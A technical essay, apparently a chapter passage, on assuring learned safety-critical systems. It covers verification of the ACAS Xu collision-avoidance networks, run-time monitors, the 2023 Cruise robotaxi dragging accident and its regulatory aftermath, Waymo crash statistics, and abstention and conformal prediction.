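ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or a strong turn (3 degrees a second), to the left or right.

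To compute the table, engineers set a large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties for alerts and changes of advice. A program then works backwards in time from the near-collisions. For each state s and advisory a, it calculates

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R contains the immediate penalties as negative numbers. P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory available in that state. An advisory scores well if, on average, few penalties follow over the rest of the encounter. The probabilities account for slow responses and for an intruder that moves unpredictably.

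The ACAS Xu table for turns covers 120 million states, each with five scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put its size at over 2 gigabytes, but older aircraft computers need it to be below about 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes. The network's advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, but it led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, these occurred 1.27 times per 10,000 encounters with the network and 1.55 times with the table.

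The single network was 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical time values and five previous advisories. In 10 million further encounters, the final set of networks had 1,451 near mid-air collisions and an updated table had 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ACAS X standards that regulators have accepted still use a table, and the networks remain research prototypes.

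### Searching for a violation

Simulation tests individual input points and can miss bad outputs between them, so a proof has to cover every point in a region. This is possible because the networks consist of simple switching units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either on, passing z along unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. The complete network is piecewise linear, made up of many such functions.

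A safety property for a region X and a forbidden advisory a has the form

for every input x in X, the network's advisory is not a

A solver searches X for an input that produces a. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

Suppose a toy network has one input, the distance x to an intruder in kilometres, and two switching units:

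h₁ = max(0, 4 − x)

h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

y = h₁ − 3h₂ + 1

The network advises a turn if y is above zero and "clear of conflict" otherwise. To satisfy the property, it must never advise "clear of conflict" at 3 km or less. Tests at 1, 2 and 3 km give y values of 1, 3 and 2, so the network passes all three.

Two units have four possible combinations of on and off. But 4 − x is at least 1 throughout the region, so h₁ is always on and only two cases remain.

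| Case | Distance | y | Lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ on | 0 to 2 km | (4 − x) − 3(2 − x) + 1 = 2x − 1 | −1, at 0 km |
| h₂ off | 2 to 3 km | (4 − x) + 1 = 5 − x | 2, at 3 km |

In the first row, y is zero or less whenever x is 0.5 or less. At 0.2 km, for example, y is 3.8 − 5.4 + 1 = −0.6, so the network advises no turn with an intruder 200 metres away. If the developers retrain the network and the weight of 3 becomes 2, y in the first row becomes x + 1, which is never below 1. Neither case then contains a violation, and together they cover every distance from 0 to 3 km, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

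With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their solver, Reluplex, lets units break the switching rule while it searches, then repairs them. It splits the problem into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the calculated limits often determined whether each of the others was on or off, as they did for h₁.

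### What the 2017 proofs found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 switching units. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and some to only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" keeps a good enough score when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
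| 2. "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in that situation | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Never "clear of conflict" when the aircraft is catching up with an intruder close ahead | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The expected advisory in four specific situations | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
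| 8. After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The engineers treated only the violation of property 8 as a fault. The network's advice in that case differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and they planned to retrain the network. They accepted the 35 violations of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. Proving property 1 took more than two and a half hours per network on average, and proving property 3 took about 11 minutes.

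### Larger networks and faster tools

Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

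Many of the tools, including the 2026 winner, calculate limits on the output and divide the region when these are too loose. In the corrected toy network, h₁ lies between 1 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y is at least 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 = −2. This limit is too low to prove the property because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different distances. If the tool divides the region into six half-kilometre pieces and repeats the calculation, the lowest limit on any piece is 0.5, which proves the property. Graphics processors can check many pieces at once.

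An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many, and large language models have billions or more. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem on the image classifier. The properties checked on image networks are also usually narrow, such as whether one particular picture keeps its label when its pixels change slightly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of collision avoidance methods in which no tool could both handle large networks and guarantee an eventual answer.

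A faulty tool could also produce a false proof. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a correct one, so a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was written in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Its high place under these rules is encouraging, but an aviation authority would want independent evidence that the tool's proofs are sound.

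### What a proof leaves open

Thirty-five networks violated Property 2, which had looked sensible, and engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. Omitting a necessary property is a more dangerous mistake, because a network can satisfy every property on the list and still be unsafe. Property 3, for example, covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying very fast. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in critical software, say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that software met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

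A proof also applies to the inputs the network receives, which may differ from the aircraft's true position. Engineers can partly allow for this by proving that small input errors do not change the advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did so around five input points. Around one of them, the advisory stayed the same when each input shifted by up to 0.025 on the network's input scale, but could change with shifts of up to 0.05. Such a proof does not cover a sensor that fails completely.

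Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In earlier competitions, one tool could prove a property while another found a violation that depended on a small tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that the details of the computation may still change the category of inputs very close to a boundary. A developer can avoid most of this problem by proving a margin, for example that y stays above 0.01, if rounding errors are known to be smaller than that margin.

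The most serious gap is that these properties concern one advisory at a time, while a collision depends on a sequence of them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every near-collision to see whether the networks could have led an aircraft there. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory immediately, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their program usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, an aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the network advised it to turn back.

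Bak and Tran also measured how well random testing would have done. In encounters at a constant altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would have produced none.

The two researchers did prove safety for a modified system within a narrower operating envelope (the stated range of conditions in which a system may be used). They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, leaving a finite number of cases. The rounded system was safe in all 3.7 million cases when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, under the same ideal assumptions and with collisions checked once a second. The proof took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner normally cruises, so this envelope would exclude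 most unmanned aircraft.

### Taking over while there is still time

Where engineers cannot obtain a proof, they can add a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the situation and the network's output against set limits. If either falls outside those limits, the monitor hands control to a backup. The engineers must then verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, but they can tolerate errors in the network.

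The monitor must hand over control while the backup can still avoid a collision. It may leave the network in control only if the backup will still be able to avoid a collision at the next check, whatever the network does in the meantime.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 200 feet per second each, so the gap closes at 400 feet per second. The monitor checks once a second, and the aircraft may take five seconds to respond, the delay that TCAS assumes for pilots. A strong turn then needs about 10 seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet sideways. If the intruder flies straight, the monitor must take over at a distance of about

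400 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 6,400 feet

If the monitor waits until 4,000 feet, the turn may start with only 1,600 feet, or four seconds, remaining. The aircraft then moves about 80 feet sideways, which is too little to prevent a near-collision. A monitor that waits for clear evidence of a bad advisory may therefore take over too late, even if its backup is perfect. An earlier handover leaves more room but interrupts more encounters that would have ended safely.

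Some monitors tighten their limits gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes guardrails for an F-16 jet based on control barrier functions. If h is the distance from a limit, this method typically requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a chosen constant. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above its minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above the minimum, it may descend at only 10.

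A backup can also be a table of stored answers. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, ran networks for simplified collision avoidance systems on all of the more than 38 million points in the original tables. Wherever a network's advisory differed from the original, they stored the original advisory in a smaller table. In flight, the system would check the smaller table first and use the network only if it found no entry. In the best designs, the networks alone matched the original table on at least 97% of the points, and the combined system matched it on every point. But the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger, and aircraft also fly between the grid points, which the comparison did not cover. The method also copies any mistakes in the original table.

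The monitor needs reliable information too. If it reads the same faulty sensor as the network, neither will detect the danger, much as the missing identification signal misled both Patriot's software and its crew. A backup action can also do harm in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

### Can statistics be enough?

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify confidence in critical systems. The most demanding ones must fail less than once in a billion uses, which by the calculation used earlier for the drone-swarm model would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Engineers of conventional software get the remaining confidence from a near-complete understanding of how it works. Learned systems cannot be understood this well, so Bloomfield and Rushby would place little trust in them and surround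 them with simpler guards.

If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and a guard misses one such error in a million, an accident occurs once in a billion uses. Each part is far easier to test than the whole, but the calculation is wrong if the same circumstances cause both to fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard may itself need machine learning to perceive its surroundings, such as other vehicles on a road. Their general doubt about verifying learned components is too strong for the smallest networks, since the ACAS Xu proofs established some of the networks' behaviour without anyone understanding the weights. Their doubt is more convincing for a camera system, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

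The history of ACAS X is the best argument for statistical evidence. No system can prevent every collision with an intruder that moves unpredictably, so regulators judge how much a system reduces the risk. The internationally accepted measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when aircraft use the system divided by the probability when they don't. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe how developers used nine months of American radar data to build models of encounters, then simulated very large numbers of encounters. For the airliner version, the developers also flew 279 scripted encounters and ran a nine-month trial in normal operations.

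Importance sampling can measure rare failures without billions of simulations by concentrating on dangerous encounters. Suppose all failures occur in one type of encounter, which makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters and ends in a near-collision 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then one in a million, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about one failure. A tester who simulates only the dangerous type gets about 100 failures in 10,000 runs, then multiplies that 1% failure rate by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate. But the tester has to know how common the dangerous encounters are, and will miss failures in any type of encounter that the simulation leaves out.

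A system can also have a good risk ratio and still cause some collisions. Bak and Tran make this point about the aircraft that the network turned back into danger, which would have been safe without any advice. The approval of ACAS X rested on more than testing, because engineers knew how the table had been calculated and could look up any entry. Katz, Moss and colleagues themselves say that simulation gives no guarantee about untested cases, and that certifying neural networks will require new procedures. Statistics are still needed to estimate how often pilots respond late or sensors fail, which no proof about the network can establish.

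### Aviation rules still being written

Europe has published the more detailed plans. Christensen and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance adds stages for training and checking a learned model to the usual development process. They say developers must show that the model behaves stably throughout its operating envelope, including at the edges, and that statistical testing alone would not satisfy this requirement. The latest draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI.

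This guidance is not yet a complete set of rules. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

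The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance on AI. It has approved a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X, but that standard specifies a table rather than a neural network. American and European standards bodies are preparing a joint standard, AS6983, for machine learning in aircraft.

Aviation software is graded from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite projects, including one that recognises runway signs, showing how machine learning could meet conventional requirements for less critical functions, up to level C. They say that higher levels need methods designed for AI. A network for ACAS Xu would probably need those methods, since a wrong turn near another aircraft could be catastrophic.

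## The Cruise robotaxi accident of 2023: when the fallback does the harm

A fallback, the action a system takes when it can no longer carry out its normal task, can itself cause harm if it is based on wrong information. Driverless cars depend on fallbacks because nobody in the car can take over. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and stopped. As its fallback, the car then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

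Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, though Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reviews' timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to provide.

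### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane had just set off from a green light. The table gives times in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman starts to cross ahead of both cars, against the pedestrian signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, in which the car has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
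| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
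| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan pointed to a possible collision almost two seconds before it happened. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, so the car did not slow down. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked because it detected an unidentified object in its way.

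Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. That seems too generous. When the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car was roughly 75 feet from the point where it later hit her. At the average braking rate it achieved after the impact, it needed about 24 feet to stop. Even with a full second's delay, it could have stopped about 25 feet short of her. Exponent itself calculated that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan's driver, who fled, bears most of the blame for the first collision, but the Cruise car would probably have missed her if it had braked in response to the collision in the next lane.

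### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit and which side of the car took the impact. In this accident, it should have identified a frontal collision, made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead, it identified a side impact, which called for an "outermost lane stop", where the car pulls over out of traffic.

The software determined where the impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. It relied largely on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The woman was lying so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car.

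The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software kept searching for somewhere to stop.

The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian had no effect on this choice, because Cruise's collision rules already treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The rules lacked a safe response to uncertainty about where that person was. Pulling over might be reasonable if the person is beside the car, but it was disastrous for someone underneath it. Exponent found no malfunction in the hardware or software. The fallback followed its rules and relied on the same faulty perception that had already failed to track her, so it was not an independent barrier in Hansson's sense.

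Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry standard defines this only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option.

The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body resisted its movement and one wheel turned differently from the others, which triggered a check designed to stop the car if it lost the ability to drive properly. Like the run-time monitors proposed for aircraft, this check did not depend on how the software perceived the road. But it was triggered only after the car had been dragging her for four seconds, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

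### Other fallbacks and their hazards

The simplest alternative is to stay still after any collision. A stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and it may leave a wheel resting on the victim. Moving is still hard to justify when someone could be trapped. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from dragging them, and W the expected harm from waiting. Moving does less expected harm only if

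p × D < W

If dragging is 1,000 times as harmful as a short wait, the car should move only when p is below 0.1%. An estimate that low would be hard to justify just after the car had hit an unidentified object that it had lost track of.

Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in 2022. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have encouraged designs that cleared the road quickly.

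The car could also wait for a remote operator. Cruise's operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood", and another saw the car already pulling over. A wait of ten seconds would probably have given them time to stop the car. But an operator sees only what the cameras show, and a network failure could strand many cars at once. If the operator cannot rule out a trapped person, the car has to wait for someone to check in person, and Cruise's nearest support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive.

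A car could also assume after every unexplained contact that a person might be underneath it, and stay still until it had established where everyone was. But it would then stop for litter, kerbs and faulty sensor readings. Reported contacts, at least, are rare enough to make this practical. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 977 separate incidents that American operators of highly automated cars reported between July 2021 and December 2024, when the rules covered almost any physical contact. Waiting for human help after each one would have caused about 23 delays a month nationwide. False readings without contact would add to that number, and nobody has published how many there are.

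Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also suggests keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is developing. A driver would very likely have noticed that the car had run someone over. But supervising a machine that seldom fails is hard, as Patriot crews found. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver on board.

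### Three weeks without a full account

Incident reports are a safeguard because every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a failure in one car can recur in the others until someone changes the rule that caused it.

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed. Poor internet connections apparently spoiled the video in the meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting. City officials, who saw the video clearly that afternoon, noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

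NHTSA received the video within hours, but Cruise's written reports to the agency one day and ten days after the accident left out the dragging. The DMV did not get the video for ten days. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "edge case", and the company's driverless cars kept carrying passengers for about three weeks with the same faulty response to collisions. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the omission "puts the safety of the public at risk", and within days Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere.

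Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. But the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm represented both Cruise and GM and that its report omits GM's internal discussions.

Cruise recalled the software in November. NHTSA (2023) lists 950 affected units and says their collision detection subsystem could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and promised to update the driverless cars before they returned to service. The company said the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. That checks the update against only one known accident, and the original rules had presumably passed tests against the accidents their designers knew about.

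The penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise offered California's Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case, and the commission set the penalty at $112,500. NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

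Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, after the accident, the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing its cost and growing competition. Teoh and colleagues consider the Cruise accident one of two that were enough to end a driverless programme, along with Uber's.

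### The record in 2026

The best evidence on driverless cars now comes from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did a separate analysis, summarised in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
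|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Injury involving a pedestrian | 93% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any injury | 81% lower |

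The top row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The IIHS result is more mixed by city, with a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This method is somewhat subjective, but it avoids counting trivial scrapes against the driverless cars. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must file.

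Both cover ordinary streets, not motorways, in cities with little snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. They are also not enough to determine the risk of death. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better.

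Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed for such a comparison. Cruise said the October accident was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 1.7 such crashes over that distance. The difference between one crash and 1.7 is not evidence that Cruise's cars were either safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

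### A good average with a dangerous rule

A fleet with Waymo's record could still have a fallback like Cruise's, and the crash rate might not reveal it. Waymo's comparison classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. If a car hits and seriously injures a pedestrian, that counts as one serious crash whether or not the car then drags her, so dragging could make her injuries much worse without changing the rate.

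A low crash rate is a good reason to prefer a fleet to human drivers, but its fallback should also be compared with other available fallbacks. Staying still would have avoided dragging the woman, with little downside, and Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. Waymo likewise says its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before each release by examining possible hazards and the evidence that it has controlled them.

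Regulators did much the same with Cruise. NHTSA's recall concerned a specific defect, and the DMV's suspension concerned the risk to the public and information Cruise had left out. Neither agency weighed the dragging against a target crash rate. Waymo had a good overall record, but in 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board still opened an investigation after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

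One argument against being too strict is that suspending a fleet over one rare fault could do more harm than the fault if the fleet is safer than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 15 more crashes with injuries than its cars over five million miles. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many.

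That argument was weak for Cruise, whose record was too short to show any such benefit. For a company with a proven record, a regulator could restrict the faulty function instead, for example by requiring every car to stay still after a collision until a person has checked it. To do so, the regulator must know what the car did after the impact. It also needs every operator's mileage to estimate the benefit that would be lost in a wider suspension, but federal rules still do not require companies to report mileage.

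## Systems that decline to advise when they are unsure

The Cruise car pulled over even though its software had lost track of whatever it had just hit. A system that could detect its own uncertainty might have stayed still and called for human help. Johnson, the systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, wants to build this ability into military decision aids, using software that monitors other software. Johnson calls it metacognition, the psychologists' word for thinking about one's own thinking.

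### Johnson's monitoring layer

In Johnson's design, the system uses sensor data about the surroundings to model the situation and make recommendations, and a human operator decides what to do with them. A second layer, with its own model and memory, monitors both the surroundings and the system's internal state. If it finds signs of failure, the system alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation. A similar diagram for autonomous machines has no operator, so the second layer would have to correct or stop the machine on its own.

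Johnson lists 14 capabilities for this layer. The table groups them and gives the state of the methods for each group.

| Capabilities | Methods today |
|---|---|
| Measuring uncertainty in outputs, predicting failures and poor performance | Abstention and conformal prediction, which work on cases like those used to set them up |
| Detecting anomalies and unfamiliar situations | Detectors that work for simple measurements and less reliably for images and text |
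| Detecting failed components | Ordinary self-tests, like the wheel-speed check that finally stopped the Cruise car |
| Identifying high-risk actions | Run-time monitors, where engineers can state the limits in advance |
| Remembering past failures and risks | Logs and performance statistics, which depend on someone confirming the outcomes |
| Judging uncertainty in knowledge and the complexity of a situation | Partial measures |
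| Predicting undesirable emergent behaviour, learning with a "self-sufficient locus of control" | No established method |

The talk presents a design but reports no trial of a complete system. In a later proposal, *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025) give a system a "mood" that improves after successes and makes it take more risks. They prove that the resulting confidence factor always lies between 0 and 1, but this follows from the type of formula they chose and does not show that the system is confident when it is right. The rule also makes a system take the most risks after a long run of successes, which is when high-reliability organisations look hardest for trouble.

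### Coverage and the errors that remain

Abstention is a system's refusal to advise on a case, which then passes to a person or a simpler procedure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out how to trade the cost of errors against the cost of refusals. In the simplest version, if p is the probability that the system's answer is right, it should refuse when

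(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a referral

If an error costs 100 units and a referral costs 1, the system should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%.

Two numbers describe how a refusing system performs:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate on answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

A system that declines to advise when unsure should be judged on both its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. A system that answers only the easiest case in 1,000 can make no errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage, because any single score requires an assumption about how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer.

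Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong. It then declines the 200 cases it is least sure of, which contain 45 of the errors. It now advises on 80% of cases (its coverage), and its error rate falls from 6% to 1.9% (15/800). People must still decide the other 200 cases. If they get 10% of them wrong, they add 20 errors, so the overall error rate is 3.5% (35/1,000). The table gives invented figures for other thresholds.

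| Cases declined | Machine errors among them | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 90% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 45 | 80% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 54 | 60% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The last row has the lowest error rate on answered cases but a worse overall result than the two rows above it. Staff get 20 of the additional 200 cases passed to them wrong, whereas the machine would have got only 9 wrong. A developer who advertises only the error rate on answered cases can therefore make a system look safer by having it pass more cases to staff, even if this increases the total number of errors.

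### When the person may be wrong too

The calculation also depends on how well people decide the cases referred to them, which are often the hardest ones. The machine would have erred on 45 of the 200 declined cases (22.5%). Referral helps only if people err on fewer of them, and it does harm if they err on more.

Learning to defer is a method in which the referral rule takes account of the person's own errors. Ignoring the cost of the person's time, the system refers a case when

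P(machine wrong on this case) > P(person wrong on this case)

Suppose a system is unsure about 200 cases and staff have time to decide 100 of them. On the 100 type A cases, the system errs 20% of the time and staff err 5% of the time. On the 100 type B cases, the system errs 30% of the time and staff err 40% of the time. A rule based only on the system's confidence refers the type B cases to staff, which leads to 20 + 40 = 60 errors, compared with 50 if the system had decided every case. A rule that also uses the staff's error rates refers the type A cases instead, which leads to 5 + 30 = 35 errors.

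To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases that record both the person's decision and the right answer. Developers train it to minimise errors in the final decisions, whether the system or the person makes them. The method's weakness is that the person's record can go out of date. New staff arrive, tired staff make more mistakes, and doctors who see only difficult cases may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. The rule would then refer cases to staff based on abilities they no longer have.

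In the Ohio State experiment, nurses did worse with wrong predictions than with no prediction. Referring an uncertain case, instead of showing an answer with a low confidence rating, prevents a wrong answer from misleading them, but it also withholds answers that would have been right.

### Conformal prediction

A system that refuses to advise below a certain confidence needs a threshold, and conformal prediction sets one with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single answer with a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It can be used, for example, with a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability.

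1. Collect 999 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.90 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%.

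If the model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 22% of heart failure and 5% of a blood clot in the lung, its list of candidate diagnoses contains pneumonia and heart failure. The system can refer a patient to a clinician whenever the list is empty or has more than one entry.

The list has a 95% chance of including the true diagnosis if the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 calibration cases. The score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when ranked with the calibration scores, and the diagnosis is on the list if its score falls in the first 950. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, though a poor model produces long lists.

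The 95% is an average over patients like those in the calibration set and over the possible random draws of its 999 cases. For any one set, the true figure will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The guarantee does not apply to an individual patient or a particular group. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones, the lists could be right for 97% of the first group (873 patients) and only 77% of the second (77 patients), which still averages 95%. A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but then it needs enough confirmed cases of the rare conditions.

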